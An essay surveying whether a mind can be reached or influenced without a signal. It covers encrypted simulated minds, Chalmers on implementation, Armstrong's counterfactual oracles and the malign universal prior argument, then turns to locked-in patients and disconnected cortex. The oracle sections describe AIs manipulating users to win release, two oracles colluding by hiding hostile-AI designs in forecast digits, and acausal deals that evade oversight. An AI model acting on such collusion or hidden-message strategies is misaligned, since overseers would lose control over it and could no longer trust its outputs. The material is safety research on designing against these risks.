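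### Is there still a mind inside?

Gottesman's story assumes that an encrypted simulation of a person can experience something. Aaronson's former student Andy Drucker had asked whether any consciousness arises where a computer is running an encrypted simulation of a human brain if the only key is in another galaxy. Nobody near the computer could tell its states from random bits. Aaronson raised the lost key in an earlier talk, which he offered for entertainment only, according to *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*. He doesn't settle the question in the later post.

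Jessica Taylor thinks the answer is probably yes. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer running the right program can be conscious, then builds up to the case of the lost key in three steps.

1. Encrypt the program and keep the key beside the computer. Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, an extra layer of software that leaves the program's results unchanged. She imagines a company that encrypts its simulated workers and decrypts only their finished work. It would be odd, she argues, if that were enough to get the work done with nobody experiencing it.
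2. Move the key a centimetre away, then another, until it is a light-year off. At no point does the computer do anything differently, so there is no point at which the mind could plausibly vanish.
3. Destroy the key. What happens a light-year away can't make an immediate difference here, so the mind remains.

The last two steps seem sound to me, but they show only that it makes no difference where the key is.

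Someone who doubts that the program was conscious with the key beside it can accept both steps and conclude that it never was. The argument depends mainly on the first step, which the company's results don't settle. They show that the computation took place, but Taylor assumed from the start that the right computation is enough for a mind.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Aaronson's post, reaches the opposite conclusion about a simulated woman who doesn't know the key. On Kosoy's definition, a program is running only if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different, judged by what the person asking knows about physics and mathematics. Without the key, the simulated woman can't work out how her choices relate to the states of the computer. Kosoy infers that the woman should expect no experiences there, though she allows that knowing the key might change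 this. This definition avoids attributing a mind to apparently random numbers, but it makes whether the program is running depend on what someone can work out, even though the machine performs the same arithmetic either way.

Taylor also thinks that if the encrypted mind knows what it is thinking, and nobody could feasibly work this out from the complete physical state of the world, then there is probably more to reality than physics describes. A commenter objects that the same reasoning would apply to rainbows, since the positions of the droplets and light waves fix how a rainbow looks to someone, even if no computer could feasibly calculate its appearance from them. Taylor answers that it isn't clear a rainbow is hard to calculate in that way, and that encryption only makes an existing problem plainer.

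The objection is stronger, at least for public-key schemes. The public key and the encrypted number together leave only one possible original, which a search of all the keys would eventually find. The physical state therefore determines the original, even though there is no practical way to read it off. In the toy scheme, by contrast, once Alice's key is gone, the 8 is compatible with every digit, and only the past makes it a 3. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified form of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being. Ambiguity like the toy scheme's would be a reason for doubt about simplified schemes, but it doesn't arise in schemes whose public key fixes the answer.

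### Which computation is a machine running?

If random-looking numbers can count as a mind under the right key, it may seem that anything can count as anything under a suitable interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

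A rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, so we can label its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s₁ to s₇. An automaton that alternates between A and B goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven steps. If "A" stands for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" for s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through the same sequence. We can group the rock's states in this way to match any other sequence, including the one that a simulated brain goes through.

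Chalmers replies that matching a sequence after the event isn't enough. An automaton's rules also cover states it may never enter. If the machine had been in state C, it would have gone to D. Nothing about the rock guarantees this, and a warmer breeze at 12:03 might have changed even the sequence it did go through.

He then finds that the trick is easy to repair. If the object has one part that reliably steps through a series of states, like a clock, and another that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial, it satisfies the stricter condition for every automaton without inputs. A sealed AI has no inputs either, so this result could undermine the claim that it is running any particular program. But Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states is a single item with no internal structure. He replaces them with automata whose states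 have many parts, each stored in its own region of the machine and each changing according to the others. Very few physical systems have the right pattern of dependence among their parts, and a system can have it without any input or output.

Chalmers doesn't discuss encryption, but his test can be applied to it. If Alice's 3 had been a 4, Bob would have received a 9 and returned a 2, and her keys would have turned the 2 into 8, which is 4 + 4. So the encrypted calculation, unlike the rock, gets the unrealised cases right. It has more trouble with the requirement for separate regions, because *Cachemir* packs as many as 32,768 numbers into one encrypted block and spreads each number over the whole block. Chalmers suspected that this requirement was too strict, since ordinary computers also move data around in memory. He suggests that a machine might implement one automaton directly and a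 second through a mathematical relation between the two. Decryption is such a relation, and his definition requires only that a suitable mapping exist, not that anyone know it, so by that standard losing the key doesn't change which program the machine is running.

Others have challenged Chalmers on different points. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, worries that a single system can implement several automata at once and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of hardware can support more than one mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the sequence of states that a given program produces. He denies that whether a system has a mind can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances.

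Whether it matters for experience what a system would have done in other circumstances is still disputed, but it clearly matters for communication. A message affects a system only if the system would have behaved differently without it. Nobody can communicate with a rock by relabelling its states, because the relabelling doesn't change what the rock does. An encrypted program can respond to a sentence that someone encrypts for it, even if nobody can ever read the response.

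## Influence without a signal: the unread oracle and reasoning by prediction

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose deliberately leaving some of an oracle's answers unread to keep it from manipulating its users.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the oracle picks whatever answer brings it the most reward, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release brings the highest reward of all. Users could remove the incentive to seek release by always switching the oracle off before they read its answer and never rewarding it for anything that happens afterwards. But then a true answer would earn no more than a false one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by earning a score only when nobody reads its answer.

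### How an unread answer earns a score

The user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months. Once the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows the user the answer. Occasionally it erases the answer, so that no human ever sees it. An automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If ε is the probability of erasure,

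expected reward = ε × (expected score, given erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the question is whether a bank will survive the month. The bank has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if savers read no forecast, or read a forecast that it will survive. If they read that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it certainly fails. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

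| Answer | Expected reward if people always read it | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will survive" | 0.9 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| "The bank will fail" | 1 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

An oracle scored on published answers would do best by bringing the bank down. The counterfactual oracle could also start a run on the bank 99 times in 100 by predicting that it will fail, but it isn't scored on those occasions. On the hundredth, the answer is erased and nobody reads it, so the bank probably survives and the prediction is probably wrong. Making ε smaller doesn't change which answer is better, because ε multiplies both scores. It does slow learning, since the oracle gets feedback only on erased answers.

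Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 made-up companies. Company number i earned 26 − i if the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. If the forecast was published, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it predicted 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A network trained on published forecasts could have avoided the error by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

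The counterfactual oracle therefore describes a world in which nobody has heard from it. People want this from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of danger should ideally prove false, because people read it and act to prevent the danger. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users needn't lose any real answers.

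### Questions that the design handles badly

Scoring an answer that nobody has read still requires an outcome to compare it with. "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone will test the treatment even if the answer is erased. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions and gave an example of how to arrange this. Funders who want to choose among a million research projects promise that, if the answer is erased, they will pick two projects at random, fund them for a year and compare them. They can then ask the oracle which project would most consistently beat a random rival.

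Asking for the formula of a new drug is harder, because if the system erases the formula, nobody can make the drug and there is nothing to measure. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict what people will write, such as the best posts on a research forum over some future period. The scorer can compare the prediction with the actual posts, but the oracle then provides only work that people would have done later without it.

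Repeated use causes other problems. A user who loses an answer will want to ask again. An oracle that predicts this will forecast a world in which people read the second answer, and that answer could be manipulative. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, a reader suggests that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers will be erased too. The reply is that such a world is very unlikely and would have a very frustrated user in it. With an erasure probability of ε = 0.01, the chance of losing five answers in a row is one in ten billion.

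The oracle must also optimize only for its score on the current question, or it might answer one question badly to make the next one easier. Erasure doesn't guarantee this restriction, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats as a separate design choice. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that training may produce a system with an aim its designers didn't intend.

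Another contest entry asks the oracle to predict the message that its user would most want to send back from a week in the future. The entrant then noticed that if a hostile AI took over during a week in which the oracle stayed silent, that AI would write the message, and an accurate oracle would predict its text. The user would then read a message from an AI that doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

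### Two oracles that predict each other

Suppose two laboratories run counterfactual oracles, A and B, and each oracle's answer is erased independently with probability ε = 0.01. When A's answer is erased, people still read B's 99 times in 100. So A earns nearly all of its score while B can influence events.

In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong sketches how the two oracles could exploit this. A hides the design of a hostile AI in the least significant digits of its forecast, and that AI would make B's forecast come true. B does the same for A. If people read B's answer and build the AI hidden in it, A gets a perfect score.

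In this simple version, though, A's hidden design helps only B, and the altered digits make A's forecast slightly less accurate. A would do better if B included a design and A didn't. Since B is in the same position, we might expect neither to include one, unless each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two copies of a program with no random element run on unconnected computers with the same input. Each can either take $1 for itself or have $3 go to the other. If both give, they get $3 each, and if both take, they get $1 each. If one took while the other gave, the taker would get $4 and the other would get nothing.

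Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Neither copy can affect the other, and taking adds a dollar whatever the other copy does, so the theory recommends taking. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Both copies run the same program and so make the same choice, which means giving indicates a payoff of $3 and taking indicates $1. This theory therefore recommends giving.

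Although the two theories agree on everything that happens in the computers, they disagree about whether a choice should get credit for something it indicates but doesn't cause. A causal theorist says that giving up a dollar just to receive good news is irrational. An evidential theorist replies that the $4 outcome can't happen, and that programs reliably earn less in this game when they reason causally.

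With programs that are merely similar, the evidential advice depends on how similar they are. If q is the probability that the other program makes the same choice,

giving: 3q

taking: 1 × q + 4 × (1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Giving is better when q is above two-thirds. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent superrationality, and Oesterheld extends the idea to civilisations too far apart ever to interact. He argues that taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to this kind of cooperation, adds that the influence is weaker over agents who are less like us.

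Agents who want different things could also strike a bargain by predicting each other, which is called acausal trade. In the definition on the LessWrong page *Acausal trade*, each agent predicts what the other wants and does it, and both benefit, even though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

*Acausal normalcy* argues that two agents can predict each other without simulating each other. Mutual simulation might never finish, because A would have to simulate B's simulation of A, and so on. Instead, each agent can reason about the other with a short proof, and some results in logic allow two such proofs to support each other without an infinite regress. Each agent still has to know enough about the other for the proof to be about the right agent.

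### Armstrong's oracle that refuses to deal

Armstrong notes that the bargain between his two oracles is "not true acausal trade", because the hostile AI can probably find out later what each oracle did. It could look up A's stored answer and reward A only if A had hidden a design too. In that case, even an oracle that reasons causally would hide a design if it predicted that B would.

His proposed remedy changes the order in which A reasons. A first assumes that it will give a fixed, harmless answer and works out what B would do if B expected that answer. B would have nothing to gain from hiding a design, so it would answer honestly. A then takes B's honest answer as given and chooses its own best answer, which is also honest.

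The remedy fails if B can convincingly pretend that it will include its design no matter what. A's best response would be to go along, so A has to recognise the bluff. Armstrong also admits that the rule is a bad way to make decisions in general. Two copies of such an oracle would both take in the dollar game, and an AI that reasoned like this would leave the rule out of any successor it designed.

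Refusing deals might not be enough. A commenter imagines two oracles that aim only for accuracy, one forecasting share prices and the other crop yields. Each simulates a world without itself but with the other in it. Suppose the share forecast contains the code of a hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people run the code, and the AI takes control of the harvest and makes the yields spell out the same code. The crop oracle forecasts those yields, and the share oracle reaches its forecast in the same way. Each forecast is correct given the other, although neither oracle has offered the other anything. The commenter suggests that each oracle should assume that every process computing its answer, including the other oracle's model of it, returns nothing.

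### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Paul Christiano has argued that agents that exist only in a reasoner's hypotheses could influence even an ideal reasoner. This reasoner uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which treats every program that runs without input as a possible explanation of the data. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The reasoner discards programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen and predicts with the rest. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, and no real computer could carry out the whole calculation.

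*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes. The post's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life and an instruction for reading off one cell would take about 16 bytes.
2. If such a program runs for long enough, beings with aims of their own evolve in it and gain control of their surroundings.
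3. They discover that their physics amounts to a short program and infer that, in some other universe, a reasoner may be using their world as a hypothesis.
4. They simulate other universes to find reasoners of this kind, and control the cells that a simple program would read, so that its output matches the reasoner's data.
5. When the reasoner has an important decision to make, they change the output to suit themselves.

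The beings' program competes with a straightforward one that simulates our universe and reads the data from, say, one particular camera. Specifying that camera among everything else in the universe takes many bits. The beings' program can leave this out because the beings work out for themselves which data matter. They can also concentrate on the reasoners whose version of the prior favours them (between one in a million and one in a billion, by the post's guess) and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. Together, these guesses imply an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

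A reasoner with little data has few ways to rule out such hypotheses. Even a lot of data might not help, because the beings predict correctly until the decision comes.

The argument depends on many things being true at once. The beings must want influence outside their own universe, think it worth the enormous resources needed to simulate other universes, and be able to control what their program outputs. There must also be a reasoner that relies on this prior when something is at stake.

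*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* denies that the beings could control the program's output. The program writes to a tape that has no effect on their world, so they can't learn what is on it by observation. For every program that writes a one in some situation, an equally simple program writes a zero. With 80 output instructions that could each write a zero, write a one or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, and the beings can't narrow them down.

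Christiano accepts that the beings would never get any feedback. But he thinks they could try many possible outputs at once, and would only have to match the right one more often than a random program happens to read the right camera. He says there is very little uncertainty that deliberate effort would beat chance by a huge margin, though he calls his overall conclusion tentative because the beings would come later in their universe's history than the camera does in ours. Both success rates are tiny and nobody has estimated either, so his confidence about the margin seems hard to justify.

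Penalising slow programs would reduce the weight of hypotheses that have to wait for life to evolve, although *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* allows that some universe might still produce fast enough reasoners. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the argument needs a reasoner powerful enough to use the prior, yet one the beings could understand and control with much less computation. A commenter replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem vary widely in efficiency.

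In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the risk is not limited to the universal prior, which nobody can compute. It applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such an AI would look for an explanation of what it observes, and might conclude that someone is simulating it and that it should do what the simulators want. Another commenter finds it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such theory, and suggests training the AI to halt and ask its supervisors when it has conflicting motives. Kosoy replies that the AI would either halt all the time or, if it tolerated small conflicts, still act on the theory.

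### Whether any of this reaches a sealed AI

A seal would not protect against the influence that Kosoy describes, because that influence happens entirely inside the AI's own reasoning. Sealing might even make the problem worse. A sealed AI receives no new observations, so it can't test a theory about who is running it, and it has no supervisor to ask.

Real outsiders are in a weaker position than imagined ones. The AI can predict them only from what it learned before its interfaces were cut off. The outsiders may be able to predict the AI well by running a copy of it, but neither side can check whether the other is doing its part.

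A sealed AI also has very little to trade with. Armstrong's oracles can bargain because people read one oracle's answer when they have lost the other's. Nobody reads a sealed AI's answers, so all it can offer is a change in its own computation. Outsiders would value that only if they meant to open the case later or cared what happened inside it, for instance because they thought the AI might simulate people who suffer.

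Suppose engineers intend to reconnect a sealed AI after ten years if it has spent the time working on a certain mathematical problem. If they announced the plan before the cut, the AI may know about it and start work, but then it was influenced by an ordinary message sent in advance. If they think of the plan a week after the cut, the AI can respond only if it guesses that they would make such a plan. If they abandon the plan the following week, nothing in the machine changes.

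An evidential decision theorist might still say that the engineers should keep to the plan, because doing so is evidence that the AI will cooperate. This argument depends on the engineers' decisions being closely linked to the AI's. With the payoffs in the dollar game, the engineers and the AI would need a better than two-in-three chance of making the same choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a committee and a language model that can't observe each other.

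None of this is communication. If two friends lose each other in a strange city and both go to the main station, they have coordinated without telling each other anything. If one of them goes to the museum instead, the other will still be waiting at the station. A sealed AI likewise keeps acting on its model of the outsiders, even if that model is no longer accurate.

Someone who runs an unsealed copy of the AI to predict what the original is doing could defeat the purpose of the seal, because the copy's text could mislead them as easily as the original's. They could reduce this risk by having a program read the text and report only a few yes/no facts, but they would learn much less.

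## Patients and brain tissue that cannot respond

Most of the arguments so far about reaching a sealed AI are thought experiments. Doctors face a real version of the problem with patients who can't move or speak, and they have tested whether these patients can still follow instructions, answer questions or write sentences. Surgeons have also created a stricter case by disconnecting a large part of a living brain from everything around it.

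### Tennis for yes

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but never respond to anyone. Doctors call this the vegetative state if they find no sign of awareness, and the minimally conscious state if they find some, such as eyes that follow a moving object. They base both diagnoses on behaviour, so a patient who was aware but couldn't move would get the wrong one.

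*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), by Adrian Owen and colleagues, describes a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a road accident. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home while a functional MRI scanner tracked her brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The tennis task raised activity in the supplementary motor area, which people use when they imagine coordinated movements. The house task raised activity in other regions, including one active during navigation. Her patterns of activity were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

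Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off these patterns automatically, without awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in regions that process language. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until the cue to rest. They also scanned a volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without any instruction to imagine something, and found no sustained activity in the regions that had been active in the patient. I think the 30-second duration is the better evidence, because the control scan involved only one volunteer.

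*Can she hear me?* (2026) describes a 2005 study in which minimally conscious patients processed language passively, with brain activity similar to that of healthy people. The activity showed that speech was reaching their brains, but not that they could do anything on request.

Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues turned the two imagined tasks into a yes/no code in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010).

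1. The patient performs each task on request, and the scanner records the two patterns for reference.
2. A researcher explains that tennis now means "yes" and the house means "no", then asks a question with a known answer, such as whether the patient's father is called Alexander.
3. At the word "answer", the patient imagines whichever scene fits, and stops at the word "relax".
4. The researchers compare the new activity with the two reference patterns.

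The cue is the same for both answers, so the word itself can't explain why the scanner shows one pattern and not the other.

Of the 54 patients in the study, five could change their brain activity on request. Four of them were among the 23 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When doctors examined the five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two. Sixteen healthy volunteers each answered three questions through their brain activity, and the researchers read all 48 answers correctly. They then tried the same method with one patient, who answered five of six questions correctly. On the sixth, the scanner showed almost no activity in the relevant regions, so the researchers could not read an answer. Someone guessing would get all five readable answers right about once in 32 attempts.

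Answering a question takes more than following a command, because the patient has to understand the question, recall the fact and remember which imagined scene stands for which answer. *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* (2015) treats the two as separate abilities. By then, 34 unresponsive patients had followed commands through imagined movements alone.

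### How often the bedside examination misses someone

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and at least one test for hidden command-following, with functional MRI or EEG (electrodes on the scalp). Of the 241 patients who neither obeyed commands nor spoke intelligibly at the bedside, 60, or about one in four, followed commands on one of these tests.

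Of the other 112 patients, who did respond to commands or speak at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) passed the same kind of test. Passing requires minutes of sustained attention and meeting strict thresholds, which the centres set to avoid false positives. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the patient understood. But even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate in the centres' own trials ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, so a failure is only weak evidence that a patient did not understand.

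Nobody has shown that the test misses hidden responders as often as visible ones. If it does, about two-thirds of the unresponsive patients could follow commands (25 per cent divided by 0.38, to correct for the misses).

By the paper's counts, 61 of the 122 patients tested with both methods passed at least one test, compared with 42 of the 231 tested with only one. But the two methods' agreement about who was responding was barely above chance, between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the methods measure different things.

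The rate of hidden command-following varied across centres from 2 to 45 per cent. The centres used different tasks and recruited patients differently, and the long-term patients had all survived their injury and reached a research hospital. A rate of one in four is a good reason to test unresponsive patients, but it may not be the rate in an ordinary nursing home.

### Does thought fade when it has no effect?

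Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. A patient in the locked-in state can still communicate by moving the eyes or another working muscle, but a completely locked-in patient has lost all such movement. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine, could in principle let these patients communicate without using their muscles.

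In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer reviewed 35 severely ill patients who had trained with brain-computer interfaces. Seven were completely locked in, meaning they could no longer control any muscle, and none of them achieved even yes/no communication. Among the other 28, those with more severe paralysis did not perform worse, which suggested that something changed when patients lost control of their last muscle.

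Kübler and Birbaumer asked whether goal-directed thinking dies out in complete paralysis. People and animals tend to stop doing things that never have an effect. If a patient's wish to be turned over never leads to anyone turning him over, he might eventually stop having the wish. The seven failures have other possible explanations. ALS sometimes damages the frontal lobes, and the interfaces may have relied on the wrong signals. Kübler and Birbaumer also left open whether someone who learned to use an interface before becoming completely locked in could keep using it afterward.

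*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They controlled an interface through their brains' responses to flickering green and blue lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3 per cent. One of them became completely locked in during that time but continued to operate the interface accurately and used it to answer yes/no questions.

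The year before, Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues had made a larger claim. They reported in *PLOS Biology* that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes/no questions using near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Spüler (2019) challenged the result in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. According to Scientific American, he couldn't reproduce it from the published data, and an independent expert confirmed his findings. Birbaumer's team published a rebuttal.

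The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated the original paper and the rebuttal. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports three cases of misrepresentation in them. A commission at the University of Tübingen also found selective use of data, missing data and undisclosed analysis scripts, according to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*. The journal retracted both papers. Jordan News' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* says that the DFG banned Birbaumer for five years from applying for its grants or reviewing for it. He took legal action, and in 2022 the DFG agreed to a settlement that left its decision largely intact.

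Because of the retraction, the results from four patients no longer count as evidence against the fading hypothesis. The retraction also shows how hard such claims are to check. A program that sorts brain signals into "yes" and "no" will produce an answer to every question, even if the patient is asleep. A completely locked-in patient can't object that the program has misread him, so checking the answers depends on complete records and a correct analysis. The measuring technique still has support. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026), a review, describes a study that used it to find hidden awareness in 7 of 50 patients who showed none in their behaviour.

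### About one letter a minute

Chaudhary and Birbaumer also co-wrote the paper that made the next major claim, which is easier to check because the patient spelled words. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS, born in 1985, who could communicate through eye movements until February 2019. The next month, surgeons implanted two grids of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his brain that plan and control movement.

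At first the researchers asked him to try to move his hand, tongue or foot, or to imagine moving them. They found no consistent response, although the neurons did react when someone else moved his fingers. On day 86 they instead let him learn to produce a signal by listening to his own brain activity. A computer converted the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, which he tried to raise or lower. He shifted the tone on his first attempt and began spelling on day 106.

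A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters. The patient held the tone high for about half a second to answer "yes" and held it low to answer "no". *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024), a later paper on the same patient, reports that he had to make each selection a second time to confirm it.

Between days 106 and 462 the team held sessions on 135 days. On 28 of those days he didn't control the tone well enough for the team to try spelling. He used the speller on the other 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44. His intelligible messages totaled 5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes, or 1.08 a minute. He asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, for socks but no shirt at night, for goulash soup through his feeding tube, and for his four-year-old son to watch *Robin Hood* with him.

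All three people who rated the text as intelligible were co-authors of the paper, and some of the text needed interpretation. Given the group's record, that is a weakness. But random yes/no choices would almost never produce a phrase like "kein shirt aber socken" ("no shirt but socks"). In the first three days the patient also correctly spelled his name, his wife's and his son's when asked, which tested the system against known answers.

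Other implants are much faster. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a man with ALS who could still try to speak, though his speech was unclear. His implant turned the attempts into text with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. In the completely locked-in man, Chaudhary and colleagues couldn't find neurons that already followed his intentions. They don't know whether the cause was the disease, the long absence of movement or the electrodes.

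His speller carried an average of 5.2 bits a minute. The US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria called for administrators to be able to log covert channels faster than six bits a minute, so his speller would have fallen below the threshold. He could still use it to direct his own care because his family and carers were waiting to act on whatever he wrote.

His case refutes the claim that goal-directed thought must end as soon as all useful movement does, provided that he was completely locked in. The researchers had found slight differences between his eye movements for "yes" and "no", though these were too unreliable to use, and they acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might reveal some remaining control. His case is weaker evidence against slow fading, because he was spelling again within about five months of losing his last means of communication. The patient with the flickering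 lights apparently never had a long gap in communication, so neither case shows what happens to someone who spends years without getting a response. The 86 days of failure and the many bad days afterwards could be due to some fading, a poor choice of signal, or the disease itself.

### Islands of awareness

Every patient described so far could still receive something from outside. The people who imagined tennis had heard the instruction, and the man with the implant learned to control the tone by listening to it. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini considered what experience might remain without such input. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input from the body or the outside world and can't be expressed through movement.

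Dreams make the idea less strange, since a sleeper can have vivid experiences with little input and almost no movement. But a sleeper can wake up and describe the dream. Bayne, Seth and Massimini discussed three kinds of tissue that couldn't report an experience: brains kept alive outside the body, clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory, and cortex that surgeons have disconnected inside a living person. They argued that researchers can't tell from behaviour whether any of these is aware, and would have to rely on measurements of the tissue itself.

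The third kind results from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain so that seizures can no longer spread. They leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient wakes up, talks and lives using the other hemisphere, so one hemisphere is evidently enough for consciousness. The disconnected half was also part of a person who had seen, heard and moved, which makes it a more plausible candidate for consciousness than cells grown in a dish.

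Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, were the first to compare the isolated cortex before and after surgery in awake patients (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, 2025). They studied ten children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large part of one in three. The researchers analysed at least three minutes of EEG from each child before the operation and at least three minutes from six months to three years afterwards.

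After surgery, large slow waves of less than two cycles a second appeared over the disconnected cortex. The researchers also measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls as frequency rises. If P is the power at frequency f, then roughly

P(f) ∝ f^β

Power at 10 hertz is a tenth of the power at 1 hertz when β = −1, and a hundredth when β = −2. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. In the disconnected cortex it fell in all ten children, to values between those of 44 healthy children in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). On the connected side of each brain it stayed close to waking values. One half of the brain therefore looked awake and the other deeply asleep for as long as the researchers had recordings.

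Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. In a survey they cite, about 70 per cent of people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience, but a good many did report some. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. The disconnected cortex also lacked the short bursts of faster activity that normal sleep produces, so its state only partly matches sleep.

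Brain scans have given more ambiguous results. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children, and their software matched the isolated hemispheres to those of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation and 24 healthy volunteers to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together and is highest when people daydream or remember. The network was still present in the eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse, but the usual opposition between it and other regions was weaker than in the volunteers.

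Bauer and colleagues say the network is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so finding it doesn't show that the hemisphere is aware. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can also persist in coma, under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. The slow waves are more informative on present evidence because they distinguish the disconnected cortex from the waking brain, but neither measurement rules out an occasional dream.

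### Measuring is not asking

Researchers explained the yes/no code to the patients in ordinary speech, and the scanner supplied the missing output. A scanner can also record the disconnected cortex's activity, but the cortex cannot receive the instruction to imagine tennis, so researchers cannot set up the code. They can only compare its activity with that of people who were able to say afterwards what they had experienced.

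In some patients the isolation isn't complete, because nerves from the nose still reach the disconnected cortex. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether this cortex distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones. If it did, that would show that a signal from outside can measurably affect it, but nobody could use a smell to explain to it that lavender means "yes". They also propose sending a magnetic pulse through the skull and recording the cortex's response on EEG, since the complexity of that response is a sensitive sign of consciousness. The pulse changes the tissue's activity without conveying a message, much as an operator might overwrite a few numbers in a computer's memory.

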